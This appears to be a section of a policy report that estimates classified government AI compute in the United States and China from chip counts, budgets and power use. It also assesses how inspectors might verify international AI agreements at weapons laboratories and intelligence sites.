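A large government purchase of AI chips should appear somewhere in the chipmakers' sales, so one approach is to subtract the chips with known owners from the world total. *How to Catch a GPU* does this with Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025. Of 20.2 million "chips", it traces 15.7 million to named companies and 1.12 million to China, which leaves 3.36 million with other owners.

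These figures are in H100e, as the largest owners' holdings confirm. The five largest American cloud and internet companies had 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in H100e, according to Epoch AI, which is about 14.3 million. Adding Epoch's estimates for xAI and CoreWeave gives:

*14.3 + 0.55 + 0.85 = 15.7 million H100e*

That is the paper's figure for traced chips.

Most of the 3.36 million H100e in the "Other" category have ordinary explanations. Epoch AI's figure for China covers only legal imports and domestic production, so any chips smuggled into China must be in "Other". Epoch's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e. Tesla has said it owns another 120,000.

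Foreign projects account for more. Nvidia got 15 percent of its 2025 data-center revenue from "sovereign AI", its name for projects that foreign governments promote and companies usually own. Epoch AI estimates that unlisted owners hold roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power, which implies a total of about 13 million H100e. About two-thirds of that probably shipped in 2025, so sovereign AI would come to roughly 1.3 million. The remainder is:

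*3.36 − 0.66 − 0.12 − 1.3 ≈ 1.3 million H100e*

This figure is rough, partly because some chips sold to Asian cloud companies as sovereign AI may later have been smuggled to China. But it agrees with the paper's own estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for.

The 1.3 million in Epoch's "Other" category is an upper limit on the number of AI chips the American government could have secretly owned at the end of 2025. The true number is probably far lower, because the category also includes dozens of small cloud companies, which may own most of the chips in it. Epoch counts every MI300A chip in "Other" as well, including those in El Capitan, which would make up only 1 to 4 percent of the category.

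The ceiling also leaves out chips that companies own and agencies use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so the chips in Amazon's classified regions count as Amazon's. They are among the 15.7 million chips that the paper treats as traced.

Knowing who bought a chip doesn't establish where it is. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch cites. Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Journalists suspect the rest went to China, but that is unproven.

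Epoch's total covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so a government system built with another designer's chips, such as China's LineShine, wouldn't appear in it. The total also excludes Nvidia's unsold inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

The method becomes less useful as companies buy more chips, because secret purchases of the same size get harder to see in the sales figures. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page last updated in November 2026. At that rate, the total would have reached about 41 million H100e by the end of September. A 1 percent error in that total is about 400,000 H100e, more than the upper estimate for all American classified computing.

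### What intelligence budgets could buy

Agencies pay for computing whether they buy chips or rent them, so an upper bound based on spending covers classified clouds as well as government machines. According to ODNI, a 2007 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish the National Intelligence Program's total budget each year. The Pentagon also publishes a total for military intelligence, although no law requires it to.

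| Fiscal year | National program | Military program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $76.5 billion | $29.8 billion | $106.3 billion |
| 2025 | $73.3 billion | $28.2 billion (request) | $101.5 billion |
| 2026 | $78.1 billion | $31 billion | $109 billion |
| 2027 (request) | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

The 2024 totals and the 2025 military request are from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The national figure for 2025 is from ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). No further detail is available. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives the $50 billion total, but the breakdown is classified.

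Estimating how many chips a budget could buy requires a price per chip. According to Epoch AI, racks of Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, cost less than $50,000 per GPU, including the network. At 2.5 H100e per GPU, that is less than $20,000 per H100e, excluding the building, cooling and power supply.

CoreWeave's plans give a fuller price. The company expected to spend $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026 and to add about 850 MW of computing capacity, or $35 million to $41 million per megawatt. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene holds 864 H100e per megawatt of technical load. At that density, CoreWeave's spending works out to $41,000 to $48,000 per H100e.

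The $9 billion that the White House reportedly approved for the spy agencies' chips would then buy:

*$9 billion ÷ $41,000–48,000 ≈ 190,000–220,000 H100e*

This estimate may be too high, since CoreWeave leases many of its buildings and doesn't have to meet the standards for Top Secret work. The planned Paducah project costs about $56 million per megawatt, including the buildings. At that price, $9 billion would buy about 160 MW and 140,000 H100e.

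The agencies could get 450,000 H100e if they already had suitable buildings and spent everything on racks. But that much hardware would need about 520 MW, eight times the design load of the NSA's Utah Data Center, and the agencies were already short of suitable halls. A fair range is therefore 140,000 to 220,000 H100e, at least three times the upper estimate for El Capitan.

Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, 200,000 H100e in one cluster could perform about 6×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4. The agencies would probably divide the chips among several sealed networks and use most of the chips to run models rather than train them. An agency that could gather the purchased chips in one place could still carry out a large secret training run.

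The request is for future chips. To estimate what the agencies already have, one can ask how much of their past budgets might have gone on AI computing. Their budgets for 2024 to 2026 add up to about $317 billion. Older chips cost more per unit of computing, so $50,000 per H100e is a reasonable average price:

- 1 percent of the three budgets would buy about 63,000 H100e.
- 5 percent would buy about 317,000 H100e.

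Renting gives almost the same result. Epoch assumes an H100 rents for $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year, so 1 percent of the 2026 budget would rent about 62,000 of them all year. A secure provider would charge more.

The percentages are assumptions, and the upper one, 5 percent, is generous. It would come to $5.4 billion of the 2026 budget, half of what the whole NSA received in the leaked 2013 budget. If the agencies had been spending at that rate, they probably would not have needed to take $800 million from other programs in 2026 to relieve their shortage. The national total rose by only $4.8 billion between 2025 and 2026, about the cost of 100,000 H100e at CoreWeave's prices. A larger purchase that year would have required cuts elsewhere, a transfer from the Pentagon, or payments spread over several years.

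Intelligence budgets don't cover all classified computing. NNSA pays for the weapons laboratories' machines, and the Pentagon has secret programs outside intelligence that could buy their own computers. The limit set by intelligence budgets is also about to rise. If the whole $19 billion increase requested for military intelligence were spent on AI data centers, it would buy 400,000 to 465,000 H100e. The $29.5 billion requested for the Pentagon's AI Arsenal would buy 620,000 to 720,000.

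The leading companies spend far more than the $9 billion request. Microsoft's capital spending in 2025 was about $110 billion, according to Epoch AI, which is roughly the entire American intelligence budget for 2026, including salaries and satellites. Google spent about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026), a market newsletter, cites a Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion for the five largest American companies in 2026, and the request is about 1 percent of that. Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the gap is too large for that to change the comparison.

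These figures make it very unlikely that American agencies had secretly matched the companies by 2026. Even so, 1 percent of the three budgets would buy six times the 10,000 chips in the worked example.

### What electricity use reveals

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses becomes heat, and a large data center needs conspicuous equipment to get rid of it. *How to Catch a GPU* works out how conspicuous at different sizes:

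| Size | Power | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container |

A 10 MW facility needs only about 2,000 square meters, so its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do.

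The paper cites an experiment by Joshua Clymer that supports a detection limit near 10 MW. His program to detect data centers in satellite images found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts. The paper acknowledges that its limit is based on this one analysis.

An owner could stay under the limit by splitting a cluster among several buildings. At Abilene's efficiency, 100,000 H100e would fit in a dozen sites of just under 10 MW each, though using them together for one large training run would be awkward.

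Satellites are less useful for secure government sites, whose locations are usually known already. An analyst can estimate such a site's maximum load by counting its chillers, but can't tell from them whether the heat comes from storage servers or AI accelerators. A classified hall inside a commercial campus would look like any other hall.

Permits and construction documents, such as those that give the 65 MW figure for the NSA's Utah data center, are better for estimating a site's size than its AI compute. They often specify cooling equipment and generators but rarely mention chips.

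Utility records would show how much power the site actually uses, and when. Most offices use less electricity at night, while data centers run almost constantly. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run almost constantly, so a large steady load could easily be something other than AI. The paper cites a government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A Verifier would also need the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government could forbid.

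The Army now requires on-site generation for new data centers on its bases, which could keep their electricity use out of a utility's records. If a base already generates its own electricity for housing, workshops and radar, outsiders couldn't separate the computers' share from the rest.

On-site generation helps hide the computers' electricity use, but it makes the heat harder to hide. A diesel or gas plant turns perhaps 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so to supply 10 MW it would burn 25 MW of fuel and release another 15 MW of heat at the plant. A diesel plant would need about 60,000 liters of fuel a day, or two tanker trucks. A gas pipeline would avoid the trucks, but the gas supplier would have records.

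These methods all work less well when the owner tries to hide the chips. The paper concludes that nobody can rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. A state could put the chips underground, or beside a factory that already has large cooling towers. The public catalogs also omit most of the world's computing. The 96 large sites that Epoch tracks held less than half of the roughly 41 million H100e estimated above.

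The main known power limits for American intelligence sites are those at Utah and Fort Meade. If filled entirely with Blackwell racks, the two sites could hold about 170,000 H100e. The power loads of the classified cloud regions and the NSA's smaller centers are secret, so the public figures can bound compute at particular sites but not across all of them.

### Why China is harder to estimate

China publishes no total for intelligence spending, so the budget method doesn't work there. The chip method is also weaker, because Epoch can name the owners of most American computing power but groups Chinese companies, universities and the state together as "China". Almost none of the Chinese stock has a named owner, so there is no smaller unattributed share to examine.

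That stock is itself uncertain. Adding Epoch's figures for legal and smuggled chips gives about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025:

*1.12 million + 0.66 million ≈ 1.8 million H100e*

Smuggling could have accounted for 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total could be 1.4 million to 2.7 million. More recent customs and production data suggest that about 10 percent of the computing power supplied worldwide since 2022 ended up in China. If the world total grew at the rate above, China's share would have been around 3 million by mid-2026.

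#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling in two ways. The first method adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, and adjusts for undiscovered cases. Reported cases total almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, and two of them, involving the server maker Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 percent of that. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each probably sells. The central estimates are 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents, respectively.

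The agreement is encouraging but doesn't justify much confidence. The result depends heavily on how many cases go undetected, and Epoch bases its central guess of a 25 percent detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The legal evidence is also thinner than the totals suggest. American prosecutors say that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers, but specifically allege in the indictment that only $510 million worth reached China.

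Trade records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The servers in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases cost about $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of similar servers, it would represent 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. Once other routes are included, this is consistent with the lower part of Epoch's range.

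A military buyer of smuggled chips could be among the hardest to detect. Epoch estimates that 18 percent of smuggled computing, about 120,000 H100e, goes directly to end users who arrange their own imports rather than buying from the dealers that journalists interview. Nothing suggests that the PLA bought most of these chips, but it could have bought many without appearing in the dealers' accounts or its own tenders.

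Price would probably not have stopped China from buying smuggled servers with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. Smuggled servers resell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, so that many would cost roughly $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, a little over 1 percent of China's official 2025 defense budget of about $250 billion.

#### Chips made in China

Domestic production is another source of error, because chips that stay in the country don't pass through customs. Epoch's figures for Huawei come from analysts and news reports and assume that Huawei sold everything it made. They leave out other Chinese designers, including whoever made LineShine's processors.

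Domestic production is still small by world standards. Epoch expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But 4 percent of Nvidia's output could still be hundreds of thousands of H100e a year, far more than a secret project would need.

Satellite images help estimate the computing capacity of individual Chinese sites. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, or about 77,000 H100e. Estimating computing capacity from power is less reliable in China than in the United States because the chips vary so much. LineShine, for example, trains slowly for a 42 MW system.

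#### The share that is military

Even a perfect count of China's chips would not show how many the armed forces use. ChinaTalk's figures provide a rough upper limit. Its central estimate for surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial work, allowing for idle time, is about 82,000 installed H100 equivalents, or 15 percent of the 558,000 it considers the minimum for all of China's AI work.

If the same share applied to the whole stock of about 3 million, the category would have:

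*0.15 × 3 million = 450,000 H100e*

This assumes that the armed forces and security agencies use the entire category, so the true number is probably much lower.

ChinaTalk's total is a weak check on the stock. ChinaTalk scaled 558,000 H100e up to 2.8 million by assuming that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any time. The plausible range is 10 to 30 percent, and each percentage point in that range changes the total by an average of 186,000 H100e, possibly more than the PLA's entire stock. A separate ChinaTalk count of chip supplies reached about 2.7 million, but it includes Western cloud computing that Chinese companies use from abroad, which the PLA presumably couldn't use for secret work.

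### Final ranges

The table compares the limits. The final American range adds the weapons laboratories' 21,000 to 48,000 H100e to the range from intelligence budgets.

| Method | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Up to 1.3 million owned by government at the end of 2025, not counting rented chips | Up to the whole national stock, about 3 million by mid-2026 |
| Budgets | 63,000 to 317,000 for intelligence agencies | No usable total |
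| Electricity | Up to 170,000 at Utah and Fort Meade, with other sites unknown | Estimates for individual sites only |
| Final range | 20,000 to 370,000 | 1,000 to 450,000 |

The bottom of the American range assumes that the intelligence agencies have almost no AI accelerators, which is unlikely given how much they use AI for translation and transcription. The top assumes that they spent 5 percent of their budgets on AI computing for three years. Their computing alone would then need about 370 MW, three times the combined load of the Utah and Fort Meade sites. Most of it would therefore have to be in classified clouds or at sites whose power use isn't public.

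If the agencies spent 1 percent of their budgets, they and the laboratories would together have 84,000 to 111,000 H100e. The estimate of about 100,000 comes from this range, which fits the reported shortage better than the higher figure does. The estimate is still a guess, since the agencies could have many older chips.

For China, the low estimate assumes that small public orders are typical of the PLA's purchases, and the high estimate comes from the 15 percent share above. A figure in the tens of thousands seems more likely than either, but the evidence for it is weak. China's upper limit is higher than the American one only because less is known about China, not because China probably has more classified computing.

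Both ranges exclude civilian machines that a government could take over, such as the Zhengzhou cluster or a commercial data center on an American base. They also combine chips on different networks, so the largest single cluster in either country would be smaller than the total.

The most useful missing number for the United States is the share of the intelligence budget spent on AI computing, including payments to cloud companies. Members of the intelligence committees could presumably work it out from the classified part of the budget. Knowing whether the share was 1 percent or 5 percent would narrow the range of estimates more than any satellite image could, and the government could publish the figure without revealing where the chips are.

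Huawei's sales records, broken down by customer, would show whether China's armed forces and their suppliers were buying its chips by the hundred or by the hundred thousand. Huawei's chips are probably more than half of China's legal stock of AI chips, and a military that worries about foreign hardware has good reason to prefer them. The records wouldn't reveal smuggled Nvidia chips.

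## Whether inspectors could enter secure government sites

A Verifier would need some kind of access to a secure government site to learn what its machines are doing. Arms-control inspectors have entered missile bases, chemical plants and a few secret military buildings, usually under rules that let the host cover much of what was there. Similar rules could probably let inspectors count the AI accelerators at a site like Lawrence Livermore. Checking how the laboratory uses them without exposing weapons secrets would be much harder, and nobody has publicly shown that it can be done.

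### Managed access at chemical, nuclear and missile sites

The usual compromise between inspectors and hosts is managed access, or inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has some of the most detailed rules. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, including a military one, and the host has no right to refuse. Inspectors can take samples, examine records and interview staff. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to substances listed in the treaty. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

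These rules suit chemicals better than computers. The host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. Traces of nerve agent can survive a hurried cleanup, but in that time a laboratory could stop a training run, copy the model to a disk and erase the logs. A host that logged off its computers would also be switching off what AI inspectors had come to check.

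No country has publicly requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the procedure remains untested at a site whose operators have something to hide. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty has no such exception.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can look around, measure radiation and take samples from surfaces. The host country can hide sensitive information as long as inspectors can still get credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear work.

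The American version, in force since 2009, has a much larger exclusion. It bars inspectors from activities of "direct national security significance" and from the places and information associated with them, and the United States decides what qualifies. At Livermore, inspectors would see only what the government chose to show them. The exclusion does little harm to the nuclear regime, because the regime's main purpose is to catch secret weapons programs in countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, and the United States has made no such promise. An AI agreement would limit the United States and China, so the same exclusion would cover some of the machines that other countries most wanted to check.

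New START, an American-Russian treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers, went further by letting inspectors into military bases. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests it as a model for data center inspections because it allowed a limited number of visits, 18 a year, to count particular hardware. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. New START shows that rivals can count each other's highly secret equipment, but counting was enough because a warhead has only one use. Counting AI accelerators would not show how they are used, since the same chips can run a physics simulation one day and train a model the next.

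### The dispute over Parchin

A host government can delay inspectors, as Iran did at Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives there for a nuclear weapon. In 2005, Iran twice let inspectors visit buildings and take samples, and they found nothing unusual. The agency later received information about a different building, which may have held a large steel chamber for explosive tests. It asked to visit that building in early 2012, and Iran refused.

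Over the next three years, satellites photographed demolition and earth-moving around the building. In September 2015, Iranian staff took samples inside while the IAEA monitored them. The agency's director general also made a short visit and found an empty room with signs of recent renovation. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to establish what had happened there. The IAEA concluded that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to carry out checks there.

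A deleted training run would leave less evidence than explosives did at Parchin. It would leave no particles for inspectors to sample, although the finished model has to be stored somewhere and the staff would remember the work. To catch a run in progress, inspectors would need access within hours, or equipment that stayed at the site between visits.

### The test ban that left out underground tests

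Negotiators can also leave out of a treaty whatever they can't agree to inspect. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which other countries could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

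Soviet resistance to inspectors delayed other agreements too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that when the superpowers reached agreements in the early 1970s, they relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence-gathering instead of inspectors.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it allowed underground tests, so the nuclear powers moved their testing underground and continued for decades. An AI agreement could similarly limit large commercial data centers and leave out weapons laboratories. A partial agreement like this can be worth having, but exempting secure sites could move AI training into them.

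In 1988, American scientists directly measured a Soviet underground nuclear test by placing a cable in a hole near the device, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. The explosion crushed each cable, and the speed of the crushing showed the size of the explosion without revealing the device's design. The two countries then ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 that limited the size of underground tests. This is an encouraging precedent for inspecting weapons laboratories, because each side learned the size of an explosion and little else about a secret device.

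### What AI proposals say about military computing

Of the main proposals, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deals most directly with military and intelligence computing. It assumes that armed forces and spy agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover even those uses. The table compares its position with the others.

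| Proposal | Position on military and intelligence computing | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Included: the article on chips covers all clusters above 16 H100e | Each country moves them to declared, monitored facilities within 120 days |
| Harack and colleagues | Included, with temporary exemptions | Verification that protects state secrets |
| Scher and Thiergart | May need monitoring, despite the security risk | Track chips, and keep them away from military sites |
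| Baker and colleagues | Included by implication: the framework covers all large-scale use and has no separate military category | Declare and account for large clusters |
| Wasil and colleagues | Silent | Ten general methods, including inspections |

Harack and colleagues describe exemptions under which a state could ask to keep a small number of sites or jobs out of some kinds of scrutiny. The agreement would limit the number and could reduce it over time. Other countries would still learn something from the size of the exemptions, such as roughly what share of a state's computing went to military AI.

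Harack and colleagues also suggest a way for armed forces to hide where their computers are. Inspectors from both sides would check a small data center built into a shipping container and seal it. The military could then move the container to a secret location, where it would keep sending evidence of compliance. If the signal stopped for too long, the container would have to come back for another inspection. They call the idea highly speculative. A rival might, for example, set off a small earthquake and work out the container's location from when its sensors detected the shaking. The idea wouldn't help much with El Capitan, which fills about 90 cabinets at a publicly known address.

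Baker and colleagues mention military AI mainly as something an agreement might regulate. One of their sample rules restricts frontier models specialized for military purposes, perhaps by limiting the use of weapons data in training. They add that small models may be enough for many military jobs, but their methods are designed for large clusters.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would be the hardest for Livermore to satisfy. The United States could declare El Capitan's building a monitored facility or move the machine to one. Moving it within the 120-day deadline would be difficult, since HPE needed about three months just to deliver the hardware. Other countries would monitor the process through inspections and could accompany officials during transfers. The treaty suggests choosing sites that inspectors can reach within 12 hours of an international airport. Livermore would easily meet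 that criterion, but inspectors would still be visiting a site that holds secrets.

### Options for a site like Livermore

Short of full inspection, an agreement could combine several weaker checks.

#### Exempt the site and cap its hardware

The simplest option would let Livermore use El Capitan as it liked, provided the site stayed under a limit on chips or power. This wouldn't show what the machine was running, but it would limit what a secret training run could achieve. It would expose little, since Livermore already publishes El Capitan's chip count and peak power.

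A cap set in chips or megawatts would soon become too generous as hardware improved. If the limit were 46,080 chips, LLNL could replace each one with a Blackwell GPU, worth about 2.5 H100e, for a total of 115,000 H100e. A limit of 36 MW would weaken more gradually. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, which would multiply the site's capacity by about ten in five years. A limit in H100e would avoid both problems, but negotiators would first have to agree on whether El Capitan counts as 18,000 or 46,000 H100e.

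A country could also get around the cap by dividing a forbidden training run among several exempt sites, or by repeatedly asking for new exemptions.

#### Count the chips as they arrive

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips would work better than searching for data centers, partly because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could follow each shipment from the factory to the laboratory and record the chips in a registry. El Capitan's chips are already installed, so inspectors would have to count them once and compare the total with AMD's and HPE's records.

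Later visits could check a random sample. If the laboratory had secretly moved 10 percent of its chips elsewhere, the chance that a sample of 30 would include at least one missing chip is:

*1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent*

If only 1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 for similar confidence. Numbered seals that reveal tampering, which the IAEA uses on nuclear material, could reduce the number of visits.

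Counting would show that the registered chips were where they should be and reveal little beyond the hardware. It wouldn't show how the laboratory used them. It could also miss smuggled chips or chips from a state-controlled factory, the latter a particular concern in China. Repairs would complicate the count because laboratories often destroy parts that have held secret data. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction or accept a growing list of chips they couldn't account for.

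#### Measure power and network traffic

Baker and colleagues describe how a Verifier could use electricity meters to estimate how much work a cluster has done:

*operations = average power × operations per joule × seconds*

A power meter would show that a supercomputer was busy but not what kind of work it was doing, and the number of operations per joule depends on the work. El Capitan draws about 30 MW on the HPL benchmark, and in 90 days at its benchmark speed it would perform 1.4×10²⁵ double-precision operations. If it drew similar power while training a model, it could perform about 1.2×10²⁶ 16-bit operations in the same time, assuming AMD's rated speed and 35 percent utilization.

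Baker and colleagues would have ordinary AI companies declare their computing jobs. The Verifier could then re-run parts of those jobs on a trusted computer to check the declarations. Livermore couldn't allow this for a weapons code without giving the Verifier the code.

Even a 10 percent error in the Verifier's estimate could leave 2–5×10²⁵ FLOP unexplained in a year, at least as much as GPT-4's estimated training. Meters on individual chips would be more accurate than one for the whole building, but technicians would have to install thousands of them inside the classified area. A single outside meter would work poorly at Livermore, where El Capitan shares its data center with Tuolumne, because Scher and Thiergart warn that readings for a whole data center are ineffective when other power-hungry computers share it.

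A device on the site's outside connections could measure how much data passes through without reading it. This would help detect a training run split between Livermore and another site. The parameters of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes in 16-bit form, so sending them once would take 20 days under a limit of 100 gigabytes a day. Compression would shorten this, and staff could bypass the device by carrying disks by hand. The device would not detect a run that stayed inside El Capitan.

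These measurements would expose the timing of weapons work. A rival might infer from a sudden rise in power use or traffic that designers had found an urgent problem.

#### Let inspectors in under limits

Harack and colleagues point out that a person walking past AI servers learns little that is sensitive, unlike a person walking past an advanced weapon. LLNL let a reporter photograph El Capitan before it held classified data. If the host turned off screens and covered other equipment, inspectors could still confirm the type of chip and the number of cabinets. If they could also choose other rooms at random to inspect, they might find an undeclared cluster. The main risk to the host would be that inspectors might see or overhear something sensitive on the way to the servers.

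Inspectors would need records to learn how the machine was used. The laboratory could give them a list showing only the size and duration of each job, much like the chart LLNL published for El Capitan's first weeks of 2025. A job that occupied half the machine for 90 days would stand out. But staff could falsify the list, or they could divide a training run into many short jobs, since training software already saves its progress regularly.

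Interviews might catch such a deception. Baker and colleagues suggest sending employees on regular visits to an office that the Verifier controls, so that managers can't tell who reported something. The two sides would agree beforehand on what employees could disclose. A weapons laboratory might accept a single question, such as whether an employee knew of a large AI job missing from the list, but it would have good reason to fear that foreign interviewers were also recruiting spies.

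#### Remove the AI accelerators

The strongest option would be to move AI accelerators to declared sites and leave the laboratory with ordinary processors. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that no accelerators remained, which would reveal nothing about the weapons codes. Los Alamos already does weapons work on Crossroads, a machine without accelerators.

Livermore could not remove El Capitan's accelerators without removing the whole computer, because the machine's CPUs and GPUs share the same chips. A replacement built with the same CPUs as France's EXA1 would need about 470 MW to match El Capitan, more than five times what Livermore's upgraded site can supply.

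Newer processors are more efficient, but some, such as LineShine's, can also train models. A better replacement would be a chip that is fast in double precision and slow at everything else. Scher and Thiergart consider a similar idea, chips that can run AI models but not practically train them, and expect development and testing to take at least two years. Chipmakers might see little profit in a simulation chip that only a few laboratories would buy.

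### Telling a weapons simulation from AI training

Almost every part of a weapons simulation reveals something about weapon design. The code includes measurements of how plutonium and explosives behave, the input files describe a warhead's shape and materials, and the results show how well it should work. Even the number of zones and the length of a run might indicate which component worried the designers.

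Simulation and AI training use a computer differently, and some of the differences are visible without reading any data. Simulations mostly use double-precision arithmetic, while training relies on low-precision matrix circuits. Chips running a simulation mainly exchange data with those handling neighboring zones, whereas training requires chips across the whole cluster to combine their corrections to the model at regular intervals. This synchronization can also make thousands of chips raise and lower their power use together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3.

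A counter that reported only how much low-precision arithmetic El Capitan did each day could reveal a lot about AI training there and almost nothing about warheads. Both sides would have to trust the counter, which is difficult when one of them controls the building. The laboratories also train their own language models on El Capitan, so the agreement would have to set an allowance for low-precision work and treat anything above it as suspicious.

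A state could also disguise a training run by adding pointless double-precision calculations and extra network traffic. This would slow the training, but perhaps not by enough. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long, because a determined government could tolerate smaller delays.

Researchers have identified programs on scientific supercomputers from their power use, but the people running those programs weren't trying to hide them. Baker and colleagues list several signals that might separate AI from other work, including patterns of data movement and the layout of the cluster, but they describe these as options rather than tested methods. Scher and Thiergart think classifying work by its power use would probably be difficult against a state, and easier if the Verifier could briefly see the code. A weapons laboratory would be least likely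 to allow that kind of access.

There is no public record of a test that used real weapons codes and had operators try to disguise a training run. Livermore could run a useful version without exposing secrets by using Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified sibling, and an unclassified physics code such as Ares. One team could try to make a training run look like an Ares simulation while another tried to detect it from power use and network traffic alone.

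### Agreements in late 2026

No AI agreement in force in late 2026 lets foreign inspectors into a weapons laboratory or intelligence site, and no publicly known negotiation would do so. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defense and lets members exempt activities that protect national security. Diplomats have spent years discussing limits on autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention, but those talks concern how weapons behave rather than where governments train models. Harack and colleagues describe the verification under discussion as weak and very indirect, because states generally check their own compliance with their own interpretation of the rules.

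Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about the computing done in data centers, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate assumes that governments build the necessary equipment and a neutral data center where both sides can run checks without seeing each other's data. A weapons laboratory would have to trust that center with records of its most secret work, or persuade its rivals to accept a count of its chips instead.
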